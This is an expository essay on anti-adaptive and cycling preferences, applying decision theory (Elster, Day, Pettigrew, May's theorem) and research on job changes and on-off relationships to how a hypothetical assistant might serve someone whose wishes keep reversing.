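The mover got something for her money if her taste for the country took most of the year to fade, but almost nothing if it faded within weeks. The now-for-now rule treats both cases the same, because the assistant looks only at what she wants today. Under Bykvist's form of the conditional rule, the assistant would ask how she rates each place once she has settled there. If the two ratings are equal, she stays put because of the cost of moving. As with the woman who married and divorced, the duration rule keeps switching and the voting rule ends in a tie.

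Von Weizsäcker thinks few people are like this. Traders could make a living by buying pianos from such people cheaply and selling them back for more, so these people would eventually learn to stop. Over human history, he argues, people who were so easy to exploit would also have survived less often. He adds that in experiments people value a coffee mug more if they happen to own it, and that parents who make a child practise the piano are counting on the child coming to like it.

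This shows that anti-adaptive tastes are expensive, but not that they are rare. A person could have them only about where she lives, and she would keep paying removal firms even if nobody set out to exploit her. Some of his evidence also concerns what people do, not what they want. He notes that people who have settled in a town usually still live there ten years later, and he counts this as evidence for adaptive preferences whether their reasons are emotional or purely rational. By that standard, a woman who longs for the country every day but can't face the cost of moving counts the same as one who loves the city.

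### Learning and forbidden fruit

The mover's first change of heart might not be anti-adaptive, because she may simply have found out what the country is like. The philosopher Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but would prefer it once he had lived there. Sending him back to the farm would restore his old preference if he had only got used to the city, but not if he had learned something. Elster doesn't treat this as a perfect test, since some addictions are also irreversible and people can change their minds again by learning more. It is still useful to an assistant, because a woman who has lived in both places twice and still wants whichever she has left is probably no longer learning about either.

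Elster thinks that the preferences of someone who has tried both options deserve more weight, and that a society could let people try things out without committing themselves. But he warns that people brought up in the countryside every second year would have "less substance as persons", even though they would choose with better information.

His essay is mainly about people who want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls such preferences adaptive, and uses the same definition in the book *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition). He calls the opposite attitude, that forbidden fruit is sweet, counteradaptive. In his example, which reads like von Weizsäcker's in reverse, he prefers London when he is in Paris and Paris when he is in London.

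Elster's preferences respond to what a person can have, while von Weizsäcker's respond to what she already has. Elster regards the distinction as only conceptual, but it could save someone who alternates a good deal of money. If she longs for the country because it is out of reach, a standing offer of a friend's cottage may be enough to end the longing, but the offer won't help if she longs for it because she isn't living there. The assistant can therefore try arranging the offer before it books a move.

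Elster finds counteradaptive preferences less troubling for ethics than adaptive ones, because they create no conflict between autonomy and welfare. Curing the fox of its sour grapes would make its wants more autonomous but might make it unhappy. Curing someone of wanting whatever she lacks would improve both her autonomy and her welfare. Elster tentatively proposes that a person's wants are autonomous only if her ranking of two options never reverses completely when the range of options open to her changes. If we treat living in the city and living in the country as two such ranges, the mover fails this condition, because her ranking reverses whichever way she moves. An assistant that served only her autonomous wishes could then not act on any of her wishes about where to live.

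Elster also considered comparing country life with country tastes to city life with city tastes, the comparison Bykvist later made along the diagonal of his grid. He worried that if the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their incomes, this comparison would favour the old way of life, even though nobody who had lived through the change would choose to go back. This is less of a problem for the mover, who chooses to go back every time.

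### When spending sets the next period's taste

The economists Jess Benhabib and Richard Day built a model in which such reversals arise from experience alone. Day (1986), in *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, gives a simple version. A consumer spends her whole income *m* on two goods that each cost 1 per unit, buying *x* of the first and *y* of the second. Her taste is a number *a*, and her satisfaction is proportional to *x*ᵃ*y*¹⁻ᵃ, which is greatest when she spends the share *a* of her income on the first good. What she consumes now then sets her taste for the next period:

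*a*′ = α*xy*

where α measures how strongly experience affects her. She doesn't know about this rule and simply buys what she currently likes best. Since *x* + *y* = *m*, her taste for the first good is strongest after she has split her money equally, and weaker after she has had a lot of it or very little.

Let *z* be the share she spends on the first good, so that *x* = *zm* and *y* = (1 − *z*)*m*. Substituting these into the rule gives α*m*²*z*(1 − *z*) as her next taste, which is also the share she spends next. With *r* = α*m*²,

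*z*′ = *r* *z*(1 − *z*).

Her share can settle only where *z*′ = *z*, which is at zero or at *z* = 1 − 1/*r*. A small departure from 1 − 1/*r* is multiplied by about 2 − *r* each period, so it dies away if *r* is between 1 and 3 and grows if *r* is above 3.

| Value of *r* | What her spending share does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Settles without overshooting |
| 2 to 3 | Swings above and below the settling point, by less each time |
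| 3 to about 3.45 | Alternates between two values |
| About 3.45 to 3.57 | Repeats in cycles of 4, 8, 16 and so on |
| About 3.57 to 4 | May cycle at other lengths or never repeat |

If *r* = 3.2 and she starts by spending 60% on the first good, her next shares are 77%, 57%, 78%, 54%, 79% and 52%, and she soon alternates between about 51% and 80%. After a period with either of these two baskets she prefers the other, so her preferences between them are anti-adaptive. Every change is an improvement by the taste she has when she makes it.

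An assistant that follows the now-for-now rule alternates between buying 51% and 80%. Each taste lasts equally long, so neither duration nor a vote settles which to serve. If the assistant compromised by holding her at the average, about 66%, she would keep wanting 72%, because her tastes respond to what she gets. Under the conditional rule, a better choice is 69% (exactly 68.75%), because she wants that amount for as long as she has it. If the assistant gives her 69% once, in a period when she wanted 80%, she will want 69% in the next. The alternation stops after that one mild disappointment, although if left to herself she would drift back into it, because each small departure from 69% grows by about a fifth per period. The mover can't do the same unless she can divide each week between city and country.

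Income has a large effect in this model because *r* rises with the square of income. A consumer with *r* = 2 settles at an even split. If her income rises by 27%, she starts to alternate, and if it rises by 34%, she enters the erratic range. Day concludes that the poor repeat the same choices, the middle class vary predictably and the rich never settle into a pattern. This conclusion comes from the formula he chose, not from observations of rich people.

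In the erratic range, forecasting is very difficult, even for an assistant that knows the formula. Suppose *r* = 3.8 and she is spending 30% on the first good, but the assistant estimates 31%. Eight periods later, the assistant expects her to want 79%, but she wants 18%. Day argued that consumers in this position can't plan far ahead and have to make do with short-sighted choices.

### Binges

Day applied a variant of the model to drinking. Drinking a little in one period raises the taste for alcohol in the next, while drinking a lot lowers it. For suitable values, drinking stays low for irregular stretches, gradually builds up and then rises sharply into a binge. A large enough binge reduces the taste so much that the drinker may behave like a teetotaller for some time. Abstinence is unstable, since even the smallest amount of alcohol starts the growth again.

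Under the now-for-now rule, an assistant would buy alcohol as the drinker's binge approached and pour it away afterwards, without ever overriding him. Day's remedy requires the drinker to look ahead and prefer abstinence to anything he will want later, even though he could be led away from abstinence by a series of steps that each look like an improvement.

Day did not fit this model to drinking records. He supports it by saying that it seems "more or less in accord" with the clinical views of alcoholism of the 1980s. The model shows that such a pattern can arise without any change in the drinker's circumstances, but studies of people who relapse would be needed to tell whether real relapses arise this way.

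### When alternating is what the person wants

Some people alternate because they like alternating, and an assistant that stopped them would serve them badly. Day thought people seek variety so often that economists should reject the idea that preferences never cycle. His example is a consumer who can afford either a skiing trip or a seaside holiday. Say a holiday is worth 3 to her if it differs from her last one and 2 if it repeats it. Ten alternating holidays are worth about 30, against about 20 for ten of the same kind. Day shows that she can foresee this, plan to alternate for ever and never want to revise the plan.

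Von Weizsäcker accepts that people want fish after several days of meat, but argues that this is compatible with fixed preferences if we look at periods long enough to contain the whole cycle. The same argument works for almost any regular cycle. The woman who moves every year also has a steady two-year pattern, half city and half country, and Day's consumer spends a steady 66% on average. Looking at longer periods hides the reversals without showing whether the woman wanted them.

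Better evidence would come from asking the person about the whole schedule in each mood, the test that separated the holidaymaker from the nurse. The skier approves of the schedule each time, while the mover always insists that she is never going back. They may also treat the option they are leaving differently, since someone who expects to return rents out her flat, whereas someone who thinks she is leaving for good sells it.

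An assistant could also tell her, before she goes, that coming back will cost twice as much as it used to. A person who plans to alternate will take the return journey into account and go less often. The mover will ignore the increase, because she doesn't expect to return.

Another test is to offer a steady mixture, for which Day's two models make different predictions. The consumer who alternates between 51% and 80% is content at a constant 69%, but someone who values change for its own sake should tire of any fixed arrangement, even a week of skiing and a week at the beach every year. If she tires of the mixture, and in both moods still approves of going back and forth, the assistant should support the alternation and look for ways to make it cheaper, such as renting in both places.

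## Careers: leaving a job and returning to it

Someone who likes alternating between the city and the country can rent in both places, but a nurse who wants to teach usually has to resign. If she later wants to return to the wards, she has to apply again, perhaps to a manager who remembers her leaving.

Suppose that each time the nurse switches between the two jobs, she is content for three months and then wants the other job until she moves. Her wishes are anti-adaptive, but with a delay. Both employers will always take her back. Her assistant follows the duration-weighted rule so that a few bad weeks can't outweigh months of steady preference.

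### A running total of months

She starts on the wards. At the end of each month the assistant records which job she wanted, and it moves her only when the total favours the other job.

| Stay | Job | Months | Total wanting nursing | Total wanting teaching | Months against her wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nursing | 1–7 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Teaching | 8–15 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Nursing | 16–23 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
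| 4 | Teaching | 24–31 | 16 | 15 | 5 |

Her first stay in a job lasts 7 months and every later one lasts 8. When she moves, the new job is one month ahead, and after three contented months it is four ahead. She must then want the old job for five months before its total is higher.

Under the now-for-now rule, an assistant that moves her after the first month of each new wish gives her stays of 4 months, and she wants to leave for 1 month of each. By comparison, duration-weighting slows the cycle without ending it, and she spends more than half her working life in a job she wants to leave. Counting the strength of her wishes changes only how fast the cycle runs. If wanting to leave counts double because she feels it more strongly than contentment, her stays settle at 6 months.

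| Over ten years | Moves | Months against her wish |
|---|---|---|
| Now-for-now | 29 | 30 |
| Duration-weighted | 15 | 74 |
| Never moving | 0 | 117 |

Each move gives her three months in a job she wants, however long she waited for it. The assistant should move her as soon as she asks if moving takes away less than three months' worth of satisfaction, and leave her where she is if it takes away more. The duration-weighted rule is never the best of the three policies, but it is also never the worst, which may be an advantage when the assistant can't tell how much satisfaction a move takes away.

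A vote with one ballot per phase is worse for her, because it ties after her second phase, as it did for the woman who started out single, and keeps her on the wards permanently. Under the conditional rule, the advice depends on how the assistant adds up ratings that drop after three months, as it did for the woman whose feelings faded in each marriage.

### Choosing one job for life

Instead of counting month by month, the assistant could pick the job the nurse will want for longest over her whole career. That worked in the calendar of S and T, where the person's wishes changed on fixed dates wherever she lived, but the nurse's wishes depend on the plan the assistant chooses. If it settles her in nursing for ten years, she will want nursing for 3 months and teaching for 117, so by the duration-weighted rule it should have chosen teaching. If it chooses teaching, the durations are reversed,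 and by the same rule it should have chosen nursing.

Counting only future months doesn't help, because what she will want then depends on what the assistant does now. The assistant could still commit her to one job, but it would need a reason other than how long she wants each one.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

The duration-weighted rule belongs to a larger family of rules. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) treats a person as something like a company made up of her selves at different times, with her present self as the chief executive who decides on behalf of them all.

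On his theory, she should choose the option *a* with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σₛ *P*ₐ(*s*) × Σᵢ αₛᵢ *U*ₛᵢ

where *s* is one way her life might go and *P*ₐ(*s*) is how likely she now thinks it is if she chooses *a*. *U*ₛᵢ, a utility, is the value that her self at time *i* in that life sets on it, and αₛᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights in each life add up to 1. Only her present beliefs enter the formula, because well-founded present beliefs already take account of what she believed before and may learn later. Her present values don't take account of her other values in the same way. Pettigrew thinks her other selves could fairly complain if she decided by her present values alone.

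His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She likes some independence at work, so she now rates a police career at 3 and a conservation career at 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity and would then rate her police career at 10. If she chose conservation, her rating of that career would stay at 5. Suppose she ignores her past and gives her present self the weight α and her future self the weight 1 − α. The police career then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

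Duration-weighting is the case in which every month has the same weight and each month's self scores the job she wants at 1 and the other at 0. The average for nursing is then the share of months in which she wants to nurse. The nurse's running total gives equal weight to every month so far and none to future months. At the end of month 15, nursing scores 8/15 and teaching 7/15. The now-for-now rule puts all the weight on the present month.

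Pettigrew's selves, however, rate whole lives rather than just naming a favourite, and his formula uses only ratings from selves who exist in the life they are rating. He illustrates this with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. After either pill you would prefer the ice cream, but you should clearly choose the first menu, because you will love what you eat.

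Pettigrew's average gives the nurse a way to choose a job for life. Suppose her ratings of teaching, averaged over a teaching career, come to 5, and her ratings of nursing, averaged over a nursing career, come to 4. With equal weights, the average favors teaching, although she would spend nearly all of that career wishing she were a nurse. Bykvist's diagonal would also leave out this longing, but Pettigrew's average can include what her present and past selves think of each career, since those selves exist whichever one she chooses.

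### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks hardly any weights are irrational, but he suggests reasons for caring more about some selves than others. He starts from Derek Parfit's view that the connections between selves often matter more than whether they belong to the same person. For example, a past self may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self, or two selves may share memories, beliefs or values.

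Pettigrew uses the argument from sacrifice against Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who for years longed to play in a band and has recently turned to particle physics. On Brandt's view, she should decide exactly as she would if she had always wanted physics, or if she had gone back and forth between the two. Pettigrew argues that she may give her years of wanting music some weight, and that she may even owe this to a past self whose sacrifices she now benefits from. The nurse's years of exams and night shifts would then count in favour of nursing, but any evenings she later gave up to train as a teacher would similarly count in favour of teaching.

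Weighting a person's selves by shared memories gives more weight to those closest in time. If each month counts a fifth less than the month after it, as in the moving averages that software uses, each of the nurse's stays lasts 5 months, 2 of them against her wish.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values, because equal weights can favor adapting to oppression. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either fight for reform or learn to approve of the status quo. Her past, present and future selves would rate the reformer's life at 4, 4 and 4, and the life of acceptance at 2, 2 and 9. The last rating is high because she would have come to like the oppression. With equal weights, acceptance wins by an average of 4.3 to 4. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and he thinks that even in harmless cases equal weights make selling out too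 easy.

This protects a person whose values might change once, but it has the opposite effect on the nurse, because the selves who agree with her change at every swing. The months in which she wanted to teach count for more when she wants to teach and for less when she wants to nurse. If the assistant gives double weight to the months in which she wanted what she wants now, her first stay lasts 5 months and every later one lasts 4, so after the first move she follows the same schedule as under the now-for-now rule.

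### Paying twice for the same ticket

If the weights shift, her preferences will often shift too, and traders could profit from that, as they could from von Weizsäcker's piano owner. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little to get it instead of *In the Heights*. In the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights* and pay again to switch. You could have had the *In the Heights* ticket for nothing by taking it in the morning and keeping it. Arif Ahmed used the risk of such losses to argue that discounting the future in the way Parfit defends is irrational.

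Fixing the weights for life would remove the risk. But the only principled fixed weights Pettigrew can find are equal ones, and he thinks no theory should require a person to give equal weight to selves so distant that she barely recognises herself in them. He argues instead that being exploitable doesn't make someone irrational. Someone whose preference changes between morning and afternoon may never meet the friend with the tickets, and no other preferences would have served her better in every situation. If she had preferred *In the Heights* all day, and the friend had made only the morning offer, she would have ended up with the show her actual morning self liked less. There is also no neutral way to average the results, because her morning and afternoon selves disagree about which results are good.

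The ticket-holder might never meet the friend with the tickets, but the nurse can't rely on that kind of luck, because the hospital and the school keep offering her a job. Unlike the ticket-holder, who changes her mind before either show starts and gets nothing for her money, the nurse gets three months of work she wants from each move. She loses overall only if the move costs more than those months are worth to her. Whichever job she wants, she would rather pay less to move, so the assistant can try to reduce the cost without favoring either job. For example, it might ask the hospital for unpaid leave before she hands in her notice.

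### Criticisms of the theory

The nurse's stays last 4, 5 or 8 months, depending on which of the weights Pettigrew allows are used. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that a theory that allows so many weights gives little practical guidance. In the book, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit the money, because his present values deserve more weight than those of a distant and different self. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits, although one could reasonably hold that her later values are better and deserve more weight. The theory can accommodate that view too if the weights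 are changed.

Pettigrew had already accepted part of this in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the blog Open for Debate, where he wrote that a person's duties to her other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room" about how much weight each should get. In the book he defends this openness, arguing that philosophers can help people by giving them things to think about as well as by laying down requirements. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Strohmaier and Messerli worry instead that moral considerations of this kind may not belong in a theory of how to pursue one's aims effectively.

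Yoaav Isaacs rejects averaging over selves and, as Strohmaier and Messerli report, thinks that a person should simply do what is best by her present beliefs and values, even if this stops her future self from getting what she wants. This goes further than the now-for-now rule, because her present wish also decides what happens in later months. During a teaching phase, the nurse might let her registration lapse so that she can never go back to nursing. If she did the same with her teaching licence during a nursing phase, she could end up unable to do either job. Strohmaier and Messerli consider the reply that sensible present preferences already take future ones into account, but think that people are sometimes in real conflict with their future selves. In their example, Luke resents his future wish to retire and go fishing, and might save less to prevent it.

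Averaging also requires comparing values between months, which Bricker had to assume was possible. Pettigrew compares careless averaging to working out the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in the north and Fahrenheit readings in the south. We can measure the values of a single self by the risks she would take. Her worst outcome scores 0 and her best scores 100. If she is indifferent between ward work for certain and a 70% chance of the best outcome with a 30% chance of the worst, ward work scores 70. But we can't tell from this whether 70 in March means the same as 70 in June, and Isaacs objects that standard utilities contain no such information.

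Pettigrew replies that people have more insight into their own past selves than into other people. Strohmaier and Messerli question whether memory is good enough for this. People go back on rollercoasters because they can't recreate the thrill by remembering it, and they can also misremember how much they valued it. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest Pettigrew could answer that any decision theory depends on someone remembering what the options were like. An assistant that asks the nurse for a monthly rating doesn't have to rely on her memory, but it still has to assume she uses the numbers the same way in both jobs. Counting months avoids that assumption by ignoring how much she minds.

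An older proposal, from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, is to ask the nurse which set of preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that preferences about preferences can change too, so the same problem arises again. Strohmaier (2021), in a review that shares the title of Pettigrew's book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that the proposal deserved more than the three pages it got there. The proposal could help if the nurse would rather be someone who was happy nursing, whichever job she was in. The assistant could then help her stay on the wards and look for ways to make the work suit her. If her answer changes with her job, the assistant learns nothing new from it.

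Pettigrew himself devotes more space to an objection he credits to Hild, that the average can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, he rates not adopting a child at 1, and at every stage he would rate being the parent of a girl called Sophie at 2, so adoption wins. But Sophie might be an introvert or an extrovert, and his feelings about each would change as he learned which was more likely. At one stage, he would give a 75% chance to the temperament he then rated at 6 and a 25% chance to the one he rated at −10, which averages 2. If he separates the two possibilities from the start, he has to combine his later feelings with his present beliefs, and the value of adopting falls to 0. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about. For the nurse, this could mean treating posts on a calm ward and in an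 emergency department as separate outcomes.

### People who tossed a coin

The assistant could instead ask the nurse afterwards whether it chose well, but the answer would depend on when it asked. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are gentle pushes towards one option. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. For three months the nurse would approve of a nudge into teaching, and after that the nurse would not.

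Timing matters in the same way for evidence about whether people are glad they quit. This evidence is also hard to collect, because people who quit differ in many ways from those who stay. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) addressed this by letting chance influence the decision, using a website where people struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin. Usually heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things alone for at least two months. Over about a year from January 2013, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses. The most popular of the ready-made questions was whether to quit a job, with 2,186 tosses, and another 120 were about retiring.

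Before the toss, people rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. Levitt surveyed them again two and six months later. About 30% named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done.

In Levitt's coin-toss study, people whose toss came up for change were about 25% more likely to report a change than those whose toss came up against it. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, they were also happier on average, especially after six months. If the two options were equally good for people torn between them, those whose toss came up for change should have been no happier than the rest. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release about the research, gives his rule of thumb that people who can't decide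 should choose the change.

The participants were far from representative of the public, since many came through the Freakonomics podcast and blog. They reported their own happiness, and some may have falsely claimed to have obeyed the coin. Many also dropped out, leaving 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. Levitt thinks these problems probably exaggerate the coin's effect on what people did, but he sees less reason to suspect a large error in the estimate of how changing affected happiness.

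If most of the people who changed jobs had been like the nurse, they would have been content at two months and wanted their old jobs back by six. The gain in happiness should then have faded between the surveys, but it was clearer in the second. Reversals as fast as the nurse's are therefore unlikely to be typical of these people. The surveys would not have detected a wish to go back that came in the second year.

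The study was also not designed to detect returns. Levitt treated quitting a job as essentially permanent and asked only whether people had done it. A nurse who resigned in the first month and was happily back on the wards by the sixth would have been recorded as having quit, and her happiness would have counted in favour of quitting.

Even a record of returns would not show directly whose wishes reversed. A retired teacher may go back to work because her pension is too small, and a nurse may have left only because her partner found work in another city. Either might have wanted the same job all along. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people which job they wanted while they were in each one, and keep asking after they returned.

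Levitt's rule of thumb is risky advice for someone who has already left a job and come back. Following it would mean switching between nursing and teaching every time she is torn. The average gain among the coin-tossers doesn't show that a fourth resignation would help her. Before arranging one, the assistant could check how long she stayed content after the previous three.

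## Relationships: couples who part and reunite

Unlike the nurse, whose employers would always take her back, someone who leaves a partner can't count on being able to return, because the partner's wishes may have changed. Researchers have also followed in some detail couples who part and reunite, which gives a better idea of how often people alternate and how they fare.

### How many couples reunite, and why

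In *On-Again, Off-Again Relationships*, the communication researcher René Dailey calls a committed relationship on-off if the couple has broken up and reunited at least once. The book's first chapter, *Description and Prevalence of On-Again/Off-Again Relationships* (2019), draws on samples of students, local residents and online volunteers. About two-thirds of people have had at least one such relationship. These relationships resume two or three times on average and last at least as long as committed relationships that never break up.

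The share is lower if researchers ask only about recent or current partners. Bowling Green State University's *Young adulthood marked by relationship 'churning'* (2013) describes interviews with nearly 800 people aged 17 to 24 in Ohio. Of those who had been in a relationship in the previous two years, 44% had broken up and reunited at least once. *It's Complicated* (Vennum, Lindstrom and colleagues, 2014) used a sample weighted to represent American heterosexual couples. Over a third of the 323 cohabiting couples and a fifth of the 752 married couples had separated and reunited. The paper also cites earlier research which found that about a third of young adults who separate from a spouse go back at least once, and half of those separate again within three years.

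A reunion, like a return to a job, doesn't show whose wishes reversed. Dailey reports that one partner starts the vast majority of break-ups, while about half of the renewals are mutual. A man whose girlfriend leaves and returns three times is in an on-off relationship, but he may have wanted to be with her throughout.

People's reasons for reuniting also vary. Some say time apart made them realise how much they valued each other. Others have children or a shared home, which Vennum and colleagues call constraints because they make it harder to part for good. Dailey thinks some people prefer an unsteady relationship to being alone, and that a few may enjoy the ups and downs.

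An article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that people in on-off relationships approach relationships much as others do, and that the cycling has more to do with how the couple handles conflict. In *Exploring the Link Between Relationship Cycling and Aggression in Challenging Romantic Relationships*, Dailey, Hazlett Dalgleish and Brass-Rosenfield (2024) surveyed 177 people in difficult relationships up to six times over four months and found that poorly handled conflict, dependence on the partner and aggression each predicted a break-up.

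### The link with distress

Monk, Ogolsky and Maniotes (2022), in *On–Off Relationship Instability and Distress Over Time in Same‐ and Different‐Sex Relationships*, followed 545 people for 15 months. Reynolds (2022) describes the design in *People in on-again, off-again relationships experience more psychological distress*. At the start, participants said how often they had broken up and reunited with their current partner, and 33.6% had done so at least once. Participants reported symptoms of anxiety and depression then and three more times during the study. Those who had broken up and reunited more often were more distressed at the start, and their distress grew more over the 15 months. Both results held after the researchers accounted for violence and for uncertainty about the relationship.

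The increase in distress came after the break-ups participants reported, so it can't have caused them. But people whose mental health was already getting worse may have been more likely to return to a partner, perhaps to feel better, as Reynolds suggests.

In the latest study, Dailey, Vennum and Monk (2026) analysed four online surveys. Dolan (2026) summarises the study in *New research links on-again, off-again relationships to increased psychological and physical symptoms*.

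| People surveyed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 383 adults, 34% in on-off relationships | On-off partners had more psychological symptoms, and more cycles went with more physical symptoms, such as headaches |
| 283 students, 44% in on-off relationships | On-off partners felt more stress about the relationship, and that stress went with both kinds of symptom |
| 306 adults, all in on-off relationships | More cycles went with more stress |
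| 99 adults, all in on-off relationships | Poorly handled conflict and aggressive communication went with more stress, most strongly after few break-ups |

The researchers had suspected that quarrels would become more stressful with each cycle, but the last survey suggests the opposite. Their proposed explanation is that couples with many break-ups are already so stressed that another quarrel adds little. The survey included only 99 people, so the result could also be a fluke. All four surveys are correlational, and none recorded who ended the relationship, so they can't distinguish the distress of someone who keeps changing her mind from that of someone whose partner keeps leaving.

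In *Romantic Unions and Mental Health*, Halpern-Meekin and Turney (2023) used five waves of data on 3,176 mothers and found that those in on-off relationships had worse mental health than those who stayed with their partners, even after accounting for differences in who enters such relationships. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Mental Health Consequences of Relationship Churning* adds that the on-off mothers fared as badly as mothers whose relationships ended.

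Breaking up and reuniting may cause distress, distress may lead couples to break up and reunite, and constant conflict may cause both. An assistant therefore can't use these studies to estimate how much distress a reunion would cause, or assume that parting for good would be easier on the person than another reunion. Monk and colleagues advise therapists to help couples decide deliberately whether to stay and steady the relationship or leave permanently. To follow that advice, an assistant needs some way of telling which of the two the person wants overall.

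### May's theorem

Suppose Ruth wants to be with Paul in some months and apart from him in others, and her assistant counts her preference in each month as one vote. The main advantage of this rule is still that the assistant needs to know only which option she wanted each month, not how strongly she wanted it.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May gave a more general defence of majority voting by proving that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions.

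| Condition | In an election | In Ruth's life |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every pattern of votes gives a winner or a tie | The assistant gets a result whatever her history |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who cast which vote | A month three years ago counts as much as this one |
| Neutrality | If all the voters switch sides, the result switches too | Being together has no built-in advantage over being apart |
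| Positive responsiveness | If an option is tied or winning and a voter moves towards it, it wins | One more month breaks a tie |

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the totals matter. If the totals are equal, the result must be a tie, because switching every vote would leave the totals unchanged but, by neutrality, would reverse any win. If six months favour being together and four favour being apart, changing two of the six to abstentions would give a 4–4 tie. By positive responsiveness, restoring one of those votes makes being together win, and restoring the other keeps it ahead. The same argument works for any lead.

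The conditions are less attractive for combining one person's wishes over time than for an election. Anonymity gives Ruth's view before the first reunion the same weight as her view after three, which rests on more experience. Neutrality treats the two options alike, although she needs Paul's consent to return but not to leave. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of voters, but Ruth's list grows every month, and what the assistant does with one month's result may change how she feels in the next.

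### When the tie-break decides

May's theorem allows the outcome to be a tie, but Ruth has to be either with Paul or apart from him. Suppose she starts out with him, wants to stay in month 1, wants to be apart in month 2, wants to be together again in month 3, and keeps alternating. At the start of each month, the assistant adds her new wish to a running tally and acts on the total. Being together leads by one vote in every odd month, and the tally is tied in every even month.

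| How the assistant breaks ties | Moves in 12 months | Months against her current wish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep things as they are | 0 | 6 |
| Follow the latest wish | 11 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 5.5 on average | 3 on average |

Her votes are tied in each row, so the tie-break determines every outcome. If ties go to the latest wish, the assistant behaves as it would under the now-for-now rule. If ties leave things as they are, the assistant never changes her situation, and her first recorded wish determines the outcome permanently. If she had wanted to be apart in month 1, the assistant would have separated the couple at once and never reunited them.

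Every tie-break except the coin toss violates one of May's conditions. Keeping things as they are favours one of the options, which violates neutrality, and following the latest wish favours one of the months, which violates anonymity. A coin toss favours no option or month, but Ruth could reasonably object if an assistant used one to decide whether she should leave Paul.

### Days, months or phases

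In the earlier calendar of S and T, counting by phases gave a tie and counting by months gave a win for S. The choice of unit can also turn a clear win for one option into a win for the other. Suppose Ruth wants to be with Paul throughout the first two of five 30-day months. In each of the other three, she wants to be with him for 14 days and then apart from him for 16. Being with Paul wins by 102 days to 48, but being apart wins by three months to two if each month is counted for whatever she wanted on most of its days.

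| Unit | Together | Apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 102 | 48 | Together |
| Months | 2 | 3 | Apart |
| Phases | 3 | 3 | Tie |

None of these units is clearly the right one. Counting days makes the vote a measure of how long each preference lasted. Counting phases gives an angry weekend as much weight as a happy year, and someone who wavers more often casts more votes for both sides. The only reason to count months is that the calendar uses them. An assistant that could choose the unit after seeing her record could often determine the result.

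### Requiring a larger majority

The assistant could require a two-thirds majority before it changes anything. That stops the monthly moves under strict alternation, because being apart never gets more than half the votes. In the five-month example, three months out of five would no longer be enough to part the couple.

However, a lasting change of heart takes very long to register. If Ruth has wanted to be with Paul for ten years and then wants to leave for good, a simple majority of months makes her wait just over ten more years, and a two-thirds majority makes her wait twenty. Counting only the latest twelve months would shorten that wait to eight months, but the rule would then work much like a minimum waiting time and would not count what she wanted for most of her life.

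### Friendship as a third option

Many former partners try to stay friends, and May's theorem doesn't cover three options. Suppose Ruth goes through three phases, each with one vote.

| Phase | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In love | Couple, friends, no contact |
| Hurt | No contact, couple, friends |
| Calm | Friends, no contact, couple |

Being a couple beats friendship, friendship beats no contact, and no contact beats being a couple, each by two votes to one. This is the same kind of cycle that arose among marriage, cohabiting and single life, and the result depends on the order in which the assistant compares the options. If it first compares being a couple with friendship, and then compares the winner with no contact, it ends at no contact. If it starts with friendship and no contact, Ruth and Paul become a couple. If it starts with no contact and being a couple, they become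 friends.

The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s how such cycles can be avoided. The options can be ordered by closeness: no contact, friends, couple. If Ruth doesn't rank the middle option last in any phase, the votes can't form a cycle. She ranks friendship last only when she is hurt, because she then wants all or nothing. If she ranked being a couple last in that phase instead, friendship would beat both alternatives by two to one. So the assistant has good reason to ask her, when she is hurt, whether she would rather go back to Paul than be his friend.

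### Voters who share a mood, and a partner without a vote

One reason to trust a majority is that many independent judgments are more reliable than one. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Ruth's judgments on different days are not independent. If she spends 101 days in one low mood, she has made something closer to a single judgment, and her majority view over those days is right only about 60% of the time. A long phase may deserve weight because she has to live through all of it, but its length is poor evidence that she was right about Paul.

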